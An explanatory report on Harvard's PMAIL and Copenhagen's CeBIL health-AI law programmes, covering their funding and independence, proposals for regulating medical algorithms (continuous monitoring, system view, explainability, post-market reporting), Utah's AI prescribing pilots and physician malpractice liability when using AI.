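# I. Glenn Cohen and the Harvard–Copenhagen projects on health AI law (PMAIL and CeBIL)

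## What are the Harvard and Copenhagen projects, who funds them, and what does Cohen do?

I. Glenn Cohen is a professor and deputy dean at Harvard Law School who works on bioethics and health law, and an elected member of the US National Academy of Medicine, according to *I. Glen Cohen*, a conference biography from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Since January 2018, Cohen has led the Project on Precision Medicine, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law (PMAIL), the Harvard part of a University of Copenhagen research programme. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charitable foundation, funds the programme.

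PMAIL is part of the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's center for health law policy, biotechnology and bioethics. Joseph H. Flom and the Carroll and Milton Petrie Foundation gave the money to found the center in 2005, according to its *Annual Report, Fiscal Year 2019*. Cohen is the center's faculty director. Besides AI, the center runs projects on subjects including psychedelics, neuroscience and global health rights, and Cohen also publishes on reproductive health law, so PMAIL is only part of the center's work and of his.

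The project began with what its founders call black-box medicine, which is care guided by algorithms whose reasoning is unknowable or too complex to follow. Its web page, the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Project on Precision Medicine, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law (PMAIL/Inter-CeBIL)*, gives the example of an algorithm that recommends a dose of insulin to a diabetic patient. Such a program might calculate the dose from months of glucose readings and earlier doses. A doctor can judge whether the dose looks reasonable and see over time whether patients who follow the advice do well. But the doctor may not be able to retrace the program's steps, because it learned its rule from a mass of records and the rule may be impossible to state briefly in medical terms. Black-box medicine is a branch of precision medicine, which fits treatment to a person's genes, environment and way of life. When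 the project launched, Cohen explained the idea to Harvard Law Today by comparing it to the way Netflix recommends films.

A few legal terms recur in the project's work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the US agency that regulates medical devices, which include some medical software. An adaptive algorithm keeps changing after it reaches the market, while a locked one does not. In malpractice law, the standard of care is how a reasonable clinician would act in the circumstances.

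People use the name CeBIL for both a place and a grant. The CeBIL centre is the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Advanced Studies in Bioscience (formerly Biomedical) Innovation Law, which the law professor Timo Minssen directs. The CeBIL programme was the first research programme that Minssen ran there with the foundation's funding, from 2018 to 2023. Its successor, Inter-CeBIL, runs from 2023 to 2028. PMAIL has been the Harvard part of both programmes.

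### Who does what

Cohen told Harvard Law Today that the Copenhagen centre and the foundation had "approached us to be part of their bigger project". Minssen holds the grants and, as principal investigator, is responsible for the research as a whole, while Cohen leads one part of it.

AI was a small part of the Copenhagen programme at the start. The University of Copenhagen's *CeBIL* page sets out five studies. Four concerned drugs: how to pay for new antibiotics, how to encourage treatments for rare and neglected diseases, how to reward the discovery of new uses for existing medicines, and whether drug makers could move from secrecy to sharing technical know-how. The fifth compared American and European law on black-box medicine. A sixth study was to combine the legal findings and connect them to the economics and management of drug development. PMAIL's published research questions are nearly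 word for word those of the Copenhagen study on black-box medicine, so the Harvard project began as part of a shared plan rather than as Cohen's separate idea. By the programme's closing conference, the study had a softer label. The University of Copenhagen's *CeBIL Final Conference Program* (2023) lists a session on "Study 3: Precision Medicine and AI", chaired by Cohen.

Nicholson Price did much of the intellectual groundwork. Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan with a doctorate in biology, was an academic fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center from 2012 to 2014 and published "Black-Box Medicine" in 2015, three years before PMAIL existed. A second article, on how to regulate such medicine, followed in 2017. Price's curriculum vitae lists the roles of co-principal investigator of PMAIL from 2018, core partner in the CeBIL centre until 2023, and senior fellow there since.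 The Petrie-Flom Center gives Price a smaller role in its 2019 annual report, which describes Cohen as leading PMAIL "with support from" the center's executive director and "contributions from" Minssen and Price.

Carmel Shachar, the executive director at that time, helped Cohen run the project until 2023, then left to direct Harvard Law School's Health Law and Policy Clinic. Shachar remains an affiliate of Inter-CeBIL. Susannah Baruch took over in June 2023, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Annual Reports*, and Copenhagen now lists both Baruch and Cohen as core partners.

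By Harvard's own description, research fellows do much of the day-to-day work, which matters when crediting a paper to "Cohen's project". Sara Gerke joined in August 2018 with what the Petrie-Flom Center called "primary responsibility for advancing the various projects". The role included doing legal and ethical research, drafting reports and recommendations, and coordinating with Copenhagen. Gerke has since moved to the University of Illinois but is still a research fellow of Inter-CeBIL. When the second grant arrived, the center planned to hire another fellow "to help direct the work", as it wrote in its *Annual Report, Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). It announced Sofia Palmieri's two-year appointment to that post in its *Annual Report, Fiscal Year 2025*.

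Cambridge has mostly worked on patent law. Its Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences said in its statement on the first grant that its director, Kathleen Liddell, would lead the study on new uses for known drugs and contribute to the synthesis. Mateo Aboy, also at Cambridge, brings expertise in engineering and the statistical study of patents. Michigan has taken part through Price. Harvard Medical School joined the first programme through a separate group, the Program on Regulation, Therapeutics, and Law, whose researchers included Aaron Kesselheim, Jonathan Darrow and Michael Sinha. "Harvard" in the programme's documents can therefore mean either that group or Cohen's team.

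The University of Copenhagen's *Collaboration* page lists four core partners for the second programme: Copenhagen itself, Cambridge, the Petrie-Flom Center and the Technical University of Denmark, which is new. Ole Lund, from the Technical University, is an expert in bioinformatics, machine learning and personalised medicine, so a programme made up mainly of lawyers now has a technical department among its core partners. Price and Kesselheim remain, but as individual fellows.

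### The two grants

The Novo Nordisk Foundation gave 35 million Danish kroner (DKK) over five years for the first programme and awarded up to DKK 50 million over five years for the second. Price lists the grants as $5,543,175 and $6,115,200. The second dollar figure is worth only about DKK 42 million at late-2023 exchange rates, which may be because DKK 50 million was the maximum award.

Both sums are for the whole programme. The foundation's announcements and the Copenhagen programme pages don't break them down by partner, and Harvard gives no figure for its share in its 2024 and 2025 annual reports. Without that figure, nobody can work out what PMAIL costs or compare its output with its budget. PMAIL may depend heavily on the foundation's money, because the Petrie-Flom Center lists AI in health care among its "fully funded" initiatives and acknowledges only the foundation's grants on PMAIL's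 page.

Harvard and Copenhagen give different end dates for the arrangement. In 2019 Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center expected PMAIL to run until the end of December 2022, exactly five years from its launch. Copenhagen dates the first programme to 2018–2023 and held its closing conference in June 2023. An extension would explain the difference, but neither university mentions one.

A larger discrepancy concerns who received the second grant. The Petrie-Flom Center wrote that it had "received a second generous five-year grant" from the Novo Nordisk Foundation in November 2023, but in the next sentence it named Minssen as grant holder. The foundation states that it gave the money to the University of Copenhagen, with Minssen as grant holder. The most likely explanation is that Harvard gets a portion through Copenhagen. The center had described the first round that way, calling PMAIL a project funded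 by Copenhagen's CeBIL programme.

Harvard and Price give the second grant's number as NNF23SA0087056, but the University of Copenhagen's *International Collaborative Bioscience Innovation & Law (Inter-CeBIL) Programme* page repeats the first grant's number, NNF17SA0027784, presumably a copying error. Authors cite these numbers when they acknowledge support, so the numbers help identify the project's output. The best available test is to count a work if PMAIL lists it on its own page or if its authors acknowledge one of the two grants.

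### Why share data, and why build the algorithm?

Cohen's first public case for PMAIL was mainly about intellectual property and had little to do with patient safety rules or malpractice. Cohen told Harvard Law Today in 2018 that precision medicine can be only as good as its algorithms and the data behind them, and that the law was failing to encourage investment in either.

Machine learning needs very large collections of data, and companies that hold such collections have no good reason to share them. A hospital chain or testing firm that shares its records bears the cost while its rivals benefit. In Cohen's view, intellectual property law did not properly reward firms for sharing data.

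Cohen argued that two US Supreme Court decisions had "undercut the protections an inventor can expect for algorithms", and might therefore weaken developers' reasons to refine them. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the Court struck down patents on a way of adjusting a drug's dose according to the level of its breakdown products in the patient's blood. The Court held that the link between that level and the right dose was a law of nature, and that the patents added too little to it. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad* (2013), it held that nobody can patent a natural stretch of human DNA merely by isolating it.

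*Mayo* shows why this might be so. Much like the method in that case, the insulin program takes a measurement from the body and returns a dose. If a court regards the relationship between the two as a fact of nature, the developer who spent years finding it may be unable to stop a competitor from using it. The obvious defence is then secrecy, but that makes the data problem worse and adds a legal obstacle to understanding software that is already hard to understand. The Copenhagen study on know-how in drug manufacturing started from a similar diagnosis, that the industry was stuck with high secrecy, low disclosure and relatively little innovation.

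Stronger patents are not necessarily the cure. An exclusive right over an algorithm or a dataset gives a firm more reason to build it but also more power to keep others away from it, so the two problems Cohen describes can call for opposite remedies. The plan for the black-box study, as the University of Copenhagen published it, also covered options other than patents: regulatory exclusivity, under which an agency keeps competitors off the market for a fixed period whether or not there is a patent, and prizes, which reward the inventor without requiring a monopoly.

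Cohen offered no figures in the interview on how far the rulings held developers back. Patenting continued, and by 2023 there were enough patents on medical machine learning for Aboy, Price and Seth Raker to publish a map of them in *Nature Biotechnology*, one of several such studies in Price's list of publications. Cohen may still be right, since firms might have filed more patents, or broader ones, if the law had been more favorable, but the map suggests that *Mayo* did not stop patenting in the field.

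*Innovation and policy challenges of AI–drug hybrids*, by Panagopoulos, Sideri, Cohen, Minssen and Price (*Nature Biotechnology*, 2026), returns to the question of incentives eight years after the launch. It reports a trend in patent applications towards drugs so tightly bound to AI software that they could be "effectively unusable without the AI". An insulin that worked safely only with its maker's dosing program would be such a hybrid.

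In 2018 the worry was that developers of medical algorithms had too little protection, but these hybrid products may give them too much. When the patent on an ordinary drug expires, other manufacturers can copy the molecule and the price falls. If patients also need software that is secret or covered by a later patent, a copy of the molecule may be of little use to them. On the other hand, a company that expects to lose its market when the drug patent expires has less reason to develop good dosing software. Patent applications are also early evidence, because they record what firms hope to own, and many of the products will never reach a pharmacy.

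### From black boxes to quantum technology

The hybrids paper stays close to PMAIL's original brief, but other recent work goes beyond it. As early as 2019, the project had expanded from diagnostic algorithms to "smart pills" with sensors that patients swallow, and to privacy law in Europe and California. Its list of publications now extends to June 2026 and includes work on AI companions, digital addiction, the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe and the surveillance of doctors by software.

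A May 2026 article by Jin Park, Baruch and Cohen discusses polygenic scores and the law against genetic discrimination. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease. These scores are a natural extension of this work because they fit the 2018 sense of precision medicine, in which personal data is used to make a prediction that affects how others treat the person.

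Quantum technology covers computers and other devices that exploit the behaviour of matter at very small scales, and its medical uses lie mostly in the future. PMAIL's list has two papers from 2024 on responsible quantum innovation and one from 2025 in *Science*, by Aboy, Urs Gasser, Cohen and Mauritz Kop, which argues for governing the field through technical standards first. The topic probably comes from Copenhagen, where Inter-CeBIL works in three areas: advanced medical computing, which joins AI to quantum technology; pandemic preparedness with antimicrobial resistance; and sustainable innovation. In *AI in Medicine*, Minssen and Corrales Compagnucci (2025) introduced a series of posts covering all three areas on the Petrie-Flom Center's blog, so a visitor to this Harvard website can easily mistake the Danish programme's agenda for Cohen's.

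The publication list does not make the distinction clear either. Of the 33 articles on the Petrie-Flom Center's page for PMAIL, at least 23 have Cohen as an author. At least two do not: one is by Baruch and a co-author, and the other, on AI in drug development, is by Minssen, Price and two colleagues. The list begins in 2023, so papers from the first five years have to be identified by their grant acknowledgements. The Novo Nordisk Foundation credits the first programme with more than 200 peer-reviewed articles and five books between 2018 and 2022, but that count includes work on antibiotics, rare diseases and drug patents, so it does not measure PMAIL's output.

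### How independent is the research?

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is an enterprise foundation, which in Denmark means a foundation that owns a business. Through its holding company, Novo Holdings, it controls Novo Nordisk, a large drug company that makes insulin and the weight-loss medicine semaglutide. The foundation also pays legal scholars to study, among other things, how the law should treat drug companies.

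The University of Copenhagen's *About CeBIL* page describes the centre's research as "scientifically independent". The Petrie-Flom Center described the programme the same way in 2019, as Minssen and Corrales Compagnucci did the grant in 2025. None of these recipients explains what the phrase guarantees. It would be a strong guarantee if the contract let the researchers choose their topics and publish without showing drafts to the funder, and a weaker one if it meant only that the foundation does not edit conclusions.

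A funder can shape research without interfering with its conclusions, by deciding which questions get staff. Here the fit between the programme and industry is close and openly stated. When the Novo Nordisk Foundation announced the first grant, its head of strategic awards, Dagnia Looms, welcomed the research as a match for the foundation's wish to link scientific discoveries with "commercial applications". Minssen spoke of strengthening Danish and European competitiveness and creating jobs. For the second programme, the University of Copenhagen promises to help avoid "over-regulation", invites industry to contribute its knowledge to the research, and lists drug pricing, product liability and the protection of patents against generic competitors among its topics. It also plans to work closely on antimicrobial incentives with several investment funds, one of which belongs to Novo Holdings.

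There is also evidence on the other side. The same list of topics includes the timely arrival of generic drugs and patients' urgent need for access, and the first programme set out to examine ways of paying for antibiotics that do not tie a company's reward to its sales. A research agenda written purely to please a drug manufacturer would be unlikely to give these topics much attention. Besides the foundation's money, CeBIL receives funding from the European Union's Horizon programme and from Danish and Canadian research funders.

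The concern is narrower for PMAIL than for the programme around it, because most of PMAIL's work is about software, doctors and patients. A paper on who pays when an algorithm misreads a scan has little bearing on Novo Nordisk's profits. But an insulin maker has an obvious stake in how long it can control a drug that comes with its own program, so the funder is relevant when weighing the policy advice in the AI–drug hybrids paper. The Sixth Circuit biography also lists bioethics advising and consulting among Cohen's outside work. Whether that creates a conflict for a given article depends on the client and the article's subject.

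## How do Cohen and the collaborators think medical AI should be regulated?

Cohen and the collaborators argue that regulators should keep checking medical AI while doctors and patients use it, and rely less on a single review before it goes on sale. They developed this position in papers from 2019 onwards, most of them with Boris Babic, a philosopher and statistician, and several with Theodoros Evgeniou of the business school INSEAD. They also oppose the popular alternative of making manufacturers explain each result their algorithms produce.

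### Locked and adaptive algorithms

Unlike a drug, a machine-learning program can change after FDA approval because it can go on learning. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) asked whether a regulator should authorise only the version it has examined or also let the program change afterwards, which they called the update problem. They acknowledge the first Novo Nordisk Foundation grant in the article, so it is a project output.

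If the insulin program is locked, patients gain nothing from the better data that its maker gathers later. The maker could ask the FDA to review a new version, but Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* that a new review costs money, may take a long time, and signals that the product already on sale has a weakness. An adaptive program can learn from new data without a new review, but it might also learn from a run of faulty readings and gradually move towards doses that are too high, and nobody might notice until patients fell ill.

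Babic and colleagues argued that choosing between locked and adaptive algorithms does not address the main dangers. They named three in their manuscript: concept drift, covariate shift and instability.

In concept drift, the relationship between the patient's data and the right answer changes. For example, if patients switch to a faster-acting insulin, the same glucose readings call for a different dose. In covariate shift, that relationship stays the same but the patients are different, as when a program built on the records of middle-aged adults starts to receive data from teenagers. If x is the patient's data and y is the right answer, concept drift is a change in p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the data, and covariate shift is a change in p(x) alone.

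An unstable algorithm gives very different results for very similar patients. Computer scientists rule this out with a Lipschitz condition, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′|, where f(x) is the algorithm's output for patient x and L is a fixed number. If the condition holds for a reasonably small L, a slight difference between two patients can produce only a slight difference in their doses.

Drift and shift start outside the software, so locking an algorithm does not protect against them. A locked program may even do worse because it cannot adjust. Babic and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to prioritize continuous monitoring over advance plans for software changes. *Continuous monitoring is necessary to reduce risk in AI*, INSEAD's summary of the article, adds that AI systems might one day help by monitoring each other.

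Some of these risks are harder to monitor than others. A hospital can spot covariate shift from the incoming data alone, for example by noticing that its patients are younger than those in the training records. To spot concept drift, it has to find out what happened to the patients afterwards, and someone has to pay to collect that information.

The FDA has since settled on a method that relies heavily on advance planning, set out in its final guidance of August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A manufacturer includes a change plan in its application. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*, the plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk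 (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need a new application. The maker of the insulin program, for example, might get advance permission to retrain it every year on new readings, provided that each version passed a stated test of accuracy.

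Such a plan removes much of the reason for leaving an outdated algorithm on the market. But it covers changes the manufacturer makes to the software, and it doesn't by itself detect when the patients have changed and the software hasn't. That risk most concerned Babic and colleagues in 2019.

### The same tool in two hospitals

In the 2020 article, which Gerke signed as a member of PMAIL, the authors went further and argued that the FDA should assess an algorithm together with the people who use it and the place where they use it. They called this a system view, as opposed to the product view that regulators take of drugs and devices.

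They cited computer-aided detection for mammograms as a warning. The US agency that runs Medicare encouraged its use financially in the early 2000s, but a later study found that doctors performed no better with the software, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with it.

Suppose, for example, that two hospitals install the same program to warn nurses when a patient is about to become unstable. In both, it catches 90% of the patients who do become unstable and raises a false alarm for 10% of those who do not.

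The first hospital uses the program in intensive care, where 100 of every 1,000 patients become unstable. The program raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. The hospital has plenty of nurses, who respond promptly to nine in ten alarms, so they reach 81 of the 100 unstable patients in time.

The second hospital uses the software on general wards, where only 20 in 1,000 patients become unstable. There it gives 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. The nurses, who are short of time, learn that about five alarms in six are false, and respond promptly to only half. They reach 9 of the 20 patients in time, or 45%, compared with 81% in the first hospital. The FDA would find the same 90% sensitivity in both places if it tested only the software.

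Improving the software may not help. Gerke and colleagues discuss an FDA example much like this: a new version of a monitoring program warns staff 15 minutes earlier, with no more false alarms. If the patient still seems well when the alarm sounds, staff may come to doubt the alarms and ignore more of them. Insurers matter too, because a doctor's freedom to overrule an algorithm means little if the insurer pays only for what the algorithm recommends.

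If the system view were followed fully, the FDA would approve a tool for a particular hospital, with particular trained users, and revisit the decision as conditions changed. The authors found a loose precedent in Britain, where the fertility regulator licenses individual clinics to perform mitochondrial replacement and then approves its use patient by patient. But that procedure is rare, while the United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals. If each used only ten AI devices, the FDA would face 60,000 separate approvals. It would also have to give up its long-standing position that it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

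Gerke and colleagues accepted that the full version was not achievable and proposed smaller steps. The FDA could demand tests of how doctors and nurses react to a tool's output, trials in the settings where hospitals will use it, periodic retraining of staff, and statistics on use. The agency already had some power to do this and had used it to require the maker of IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease, to train users in taking good images. Gerke and colleagues compared buying such a tool to hiring an employee, whose test scores do not show how well they will work with an existing team. These proposals are the most persuasive part of the article because a manufacturer could actually collect the evidence.

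### Should regulators require explanations?

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in *Science* in 2021 and supported by the first grant, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should not make explanations a condition of selling black-box medical AI. Many lawmakers and academics have called for such explanations.

Their case depends on a distinction between interpretable and explainable AI. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow, such as a formula that adds up a few weighted factors. Explainable AI, as engineers usually mean it, leaves the black box in place and adds a second program. This program fits a simple formula to the black box's predictions, rather than to what happened to the patients, and presents the factors that weigh most in that formula as the explanation.

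In a later paper, *Justifiability and AI* (2026), Babic, Cohen and the philosopher Julian Savulescu describe the two best-known methods of explaining a black box's predictions. LIME fits a straight-line formula around a single case, such as one person's rejected loan application. A straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere, so the formula that fits one applicant will not fit the next. SHAP borrows a rule for sharing costs from game theory. Suppose a taxi costs $10 if Alice books first, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob $12.50. SHAP similarly divides a prediction among the patient's characteristics. The shares are fair, but they do not describe the steps the black box took.

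A doctor who reads such an account may therefore feel better informed without being so, which the 2021 article calls "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels of the image may also change the account completely. And if regulators allow only algorithms that a simple formula can imitate, they may rule out the most accurate ones for tasks such as reading scans. Babic and colleagues would prefer the FDA to ask for clinical trials of higher-risk devices. Most AI devices had reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, under which a manufacturer shows, usually without a trial, that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

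They made an exception for rationing. If a hospital used AI to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they thought it should use an interpretable model from the start, even if that model was somewhat less accurate.

Cohen disclosed in the article that he was an ethics consultant for Otsuka and Dawnlight and served on an ethics advisory board at Illumina. The article is hard to read as a favour to industry, because although not requiring explanations would save device makers some work, the trials proposed in it could cost them much more.

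The philosopher Buijsman (2026) gives the best reply in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but points out that an accurate algorithm doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55.5% on their own and 53.9% with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time, largely because they stuck to their first answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 recruiters judged job candidates less accurately with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, because they made less effort. Buijsman argues that people who can see the reasons for a recommendation are better able to tell when to trust it. They can also challenge a decision and help prevent the same mistake from happening again.

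This is awkward for Cohen and the collaborators because it uses their own system view against them. If doctors' reactions determine whether a tool works, then what doctors can understand about the tool matters too. Still, there is little evidence that explanations would help. Buijsman reports that standard explanation methods have improved people's decisions little or not at all, and finds better results in only a few studies with explanations tailored to the task. The hotel and recruitment experiments also concern settings quite different from a hospital ward. So the case against requiring today's explanation methods holds up, but it would not apply to an explanation that really showed how the algorithm worked. Buijsman would not ban opaque AI either, but would confine it to supporting roles in which a person can still explain the final decision.

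In the 2026 paper, which also acknowledges the first grant, Babic and colleagues propose asking for a justification instead. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that the act was right. A court of appeal considers normative reasons when it examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what the judge was privately thinking. Similarly, a patient placed 57th in the queue for a kidney needs to know whether the order is fair. An answer would refer to medical need, the chance of a successful transplant and a commitment to ignore race. People would have to supply it, because Babic and colleagues doubt that moral reasoning can be left to a machine.

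This moves away from the 2021 position. The authors still favour interpretable models where those models work, but they now hold that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without understanding it. They apply this view to organ allocation, which closely resembles the dialysis case.

Their own hypothetical about a transparent algorithm for allocating organs shows the difficulty. The algorithm is fair except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. They say that understanding it would reduce trust, so understanding is not enough for trust. That is correct, but understanding the algorithm is also how someone would discover the fault. With a black box, somebody would have to think of comparing the results for people who drive red sports cars. They also leave open whether a justification should rest on a fair process, a fair pattern of results or both. Until someone settles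 that, a regulator could not easily turn the idea into a rule.

### What the FDA learns after a device is on sale

Regulators who rely on monitoring need good information about devices in use. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's main source of this information, MAUDE, a database of reported deaths, injuries and malfunctions. The study, which PMAIL lists among its publications, covers 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023 and 943 reports about them.

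A machine that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose monitor (275) account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The authors also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Reports are clearly concentrated in a few products, but the 98% figure is unreliable because the four largest product categories in the authors' own table hold only 776 reports, or 82%.

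A large number of reports doesn't show that a product is dangerous, either. The FDA doesn't know how often people use each device, and a careful manufacturer may report more. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither report attributed the death to the device. One injury followed a heart analysis that wrongly came back negative, but the company traced the error to a human analyst. But a patient-monitoring system with only two reports had twice failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

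None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with about 22% of reports for medical devices generally. Location matters especially for AI because a program may work well in one hospital and badly in another.

A deeper problem is that MAUDE collects reports of individual accidents, while many failures of AI show up only across a group of patients. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program hasn't malfunctioned, because its estimate left a 20% chance of that. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, even though no single case would have prompted a report. Doctors who find a tool useless and stop looking at it also have nothing to report.

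*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a separate study of clearances up to July 2023, found reported adverse events for only 5.2% of AI devices, a lower rate than for other devices cleared the same way. This could mean that AI devices are safer or that their failures are harder to see.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months whether they have significantly changed the training data and whether the conditions of use have changed. Manufacturers would also compare results for similar patients, to test for instability, and for different demographic groups. Labels like those on food would show hospitals which patients the device had been tested on. These measures address the risks described in the 2019 article. Their main weakness is that manufacturers would be reporting on themselves, often without knowing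 who their customers' patients are. Babic and colleagues concede that manufacturers can miss changes in the conditions of use. Hospitals have much of the missing information, but the proposal would require less of them.

### Europe, the states and Utah's prescriptions

European law puts more of the burden on hospitals. The Petrie-Flom Center lists a 2024 article by Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Cohen and Minssen on what the European Union's AI Act means for US health care. The Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, including American companies. As adopted in 2024, it treats updates similarly to the FDA. Under Article 43, changes that the maker set out at the first assessment do not require a new one. But Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor how it performs and assign trained people to oversee it, which is closer to the system view than anything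 in the FDA's change plans.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, including those based on AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The organisation making the decision must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. It could probably do that without showing how the AI works internally, so the duty may be easier to reconcile with the 2021 article than the phrase "right to an explanation" suggests.

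In the United States, authority over the setting where medical AI is used belongs largely to the states, which license doctors and pharmacists. Cohen wrote about American regulation of health AI with the Stanford professor Michelle Mello in *JAMA* in March 2025. In February 2026 he wrote there with Shachar, David Blumenthal and Nicole Huberfeld about preemption, the rule by which federal law overrides state law. Preemption would appeal to companies that would otherwise face 50 sets of rules. On the system view, the danger is that if Congress overrode state laws on medical AI without giving a federal agency power over how doctors and hospitals use it, nobody might be left to regulate that use.

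Utah has used this authority to run a pilot programme in which AI renews prescriptions. In April 2026 Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Cohen published an article on the programme in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describing it in the title as "Autonomous AI Managing Patient Care". By October the state was letting one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

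On 5 October Utah went further and let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

Gerke and colleagues suggested in 2020 that more autonomous systems might be easier to evaluate, because regulators would no longer have to predict how a doctor would react to the advice. Utah's pilots put that idea into practice, but they also remove the person most likely to catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. The acne pilot's staged checks are a form of the continuous monitoring that Cohen and the collaborators have wanted since 2019. But a physician who reviews a prescription can judge only whether it was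 reasonable, so Utah would also have to follow up with the patients to learn whether the treatment worked.

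## What do they say about liability, consent and patient data?

When a patient is harmed after a doctor has used AI, the doctor's liability under American malpractice law depends mainly on whether the doctor gave standard care, and the AI's advice makes little difference. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) reached this conclusion in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, a two-page *JAMA* article for which they acknowledge the first Novo Nordisk Foundation grant.

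### Eight ways the advice can turn out

Their example is bevacizumab, a drug for ovarian cancer. Dai and Singh (2021) recount it in *AI on Call*, where the standard plan is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight every three weeks and the unusual plan is 75 mg. The AI recommends one of the two doses, the recommendation is right or wrong for this patient, and the doctor follows or rejects it. The table assumes that one of the two doses suits the patient and the other causes harm.

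| AI recommends | AI is | Doctor | Dose given | Patient | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mg (standard) | right | follows | 15 mg | unharmed | no |
| 15 mg (standard) | right | rejects | 75 mg | harmed | probably |
| 15 mg (standard) | wrong | follows | 15 mg | harmed | probably not |
| 15 mg (standard) | wrong | rejects | 75 mg | unharmed | no |
| 75 mg (unusual) | right | follows | 75 mg | unharmed | no |
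| 75 mg (unusual) | right | rejects | 15 mg | harmed | probably not |
| 75 mg (unusual) | wrong | follows | 75 mg | harmed | probably |
| 75 mg (unusual) | wrong | rejects | 15 mg | unharmed | no |

A doctor is likely to be liable only if they give an unusual dose and it harms the patient, even if the AI recommended that dose. A doctor who gives the standard dose is legally safe, even if the AI correctly advised against it.

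Suppose the AI recommends 75 mg for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If the doctor always follows it, 20 patients suffer harm and each may have a good malpractice claim. If the doctor gives all 100 the standard dose, 80 suffer harm but probably none has a claim. A doctor who worries mainly about lawsuits will choose the standard dose. The legally safest use of AI is therefore as a "confirmatory tool" for what the doctor would have done anyway. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, the article also advised doctors to ask their malpractice insurers how they cover AI, and to join their hospitals in pressing for better terms.

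Doctors can also avoid the conflict by not consulting the AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) explains that a doctor who consults an AI tool in a very uncertain case and then doesn't follow its advice may face legal risk if something goes wrong. This risk discourages doctors from using AI in the cases where a second opinion might help most.

The law could change without new legislation, because the standard of care depends largely on what competent doctors do. Once enough doctors in a field follow AI advice, following it could become legally safe. Rejecting it would probably stay safe for some time after that, since courts usually protect doctors who follow the practice of a "respectable minority" of their profession. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau warned in 2019 that doctors who eventually had to defer to AI would lose the skill to notice its mistakes.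 Price, Gerke and Cohen think this is fairly unlikely for now, partly because of the same protection for minority practice.

### Would jurors agree?

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) presented the ovarian cancer case to a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. They analysed 1,356 answers; most of the people they excluded had failed comprehension questions. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended either a standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, so the experiment covers the four harmful cases in the table.

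Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. The doctor who followed the AI's standard advice scored highest, at 5.77, and the one who rejected it scored lowest, at 3.87. The doctor who followed unusual advice scored 5.09, while the one who rejected it and gave the standard dose scored 4.55. Under the 2019 analysis, the first of these two should lose in court and the second should win, but participants rated the first slightly higher. Tobia and colleagues concluded that jurors give credit both for standard care and for following the AI, so malpractice law might even encourage doctors to use it.

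Price, Gerke and Cohen replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine*. They took the results as a sign that AI might be closer to the standard of care than lawyers had thought, but doubted that the ratings would predict verdicts. Few malpractice cases reach a jury, because most settle and a judge can end a case if nobody can reasonably dispute that the doctor gave standard care. The doctor who rejected the unusual dose would probably win that way. Real jurors also receive instructions on the law and deliberate.

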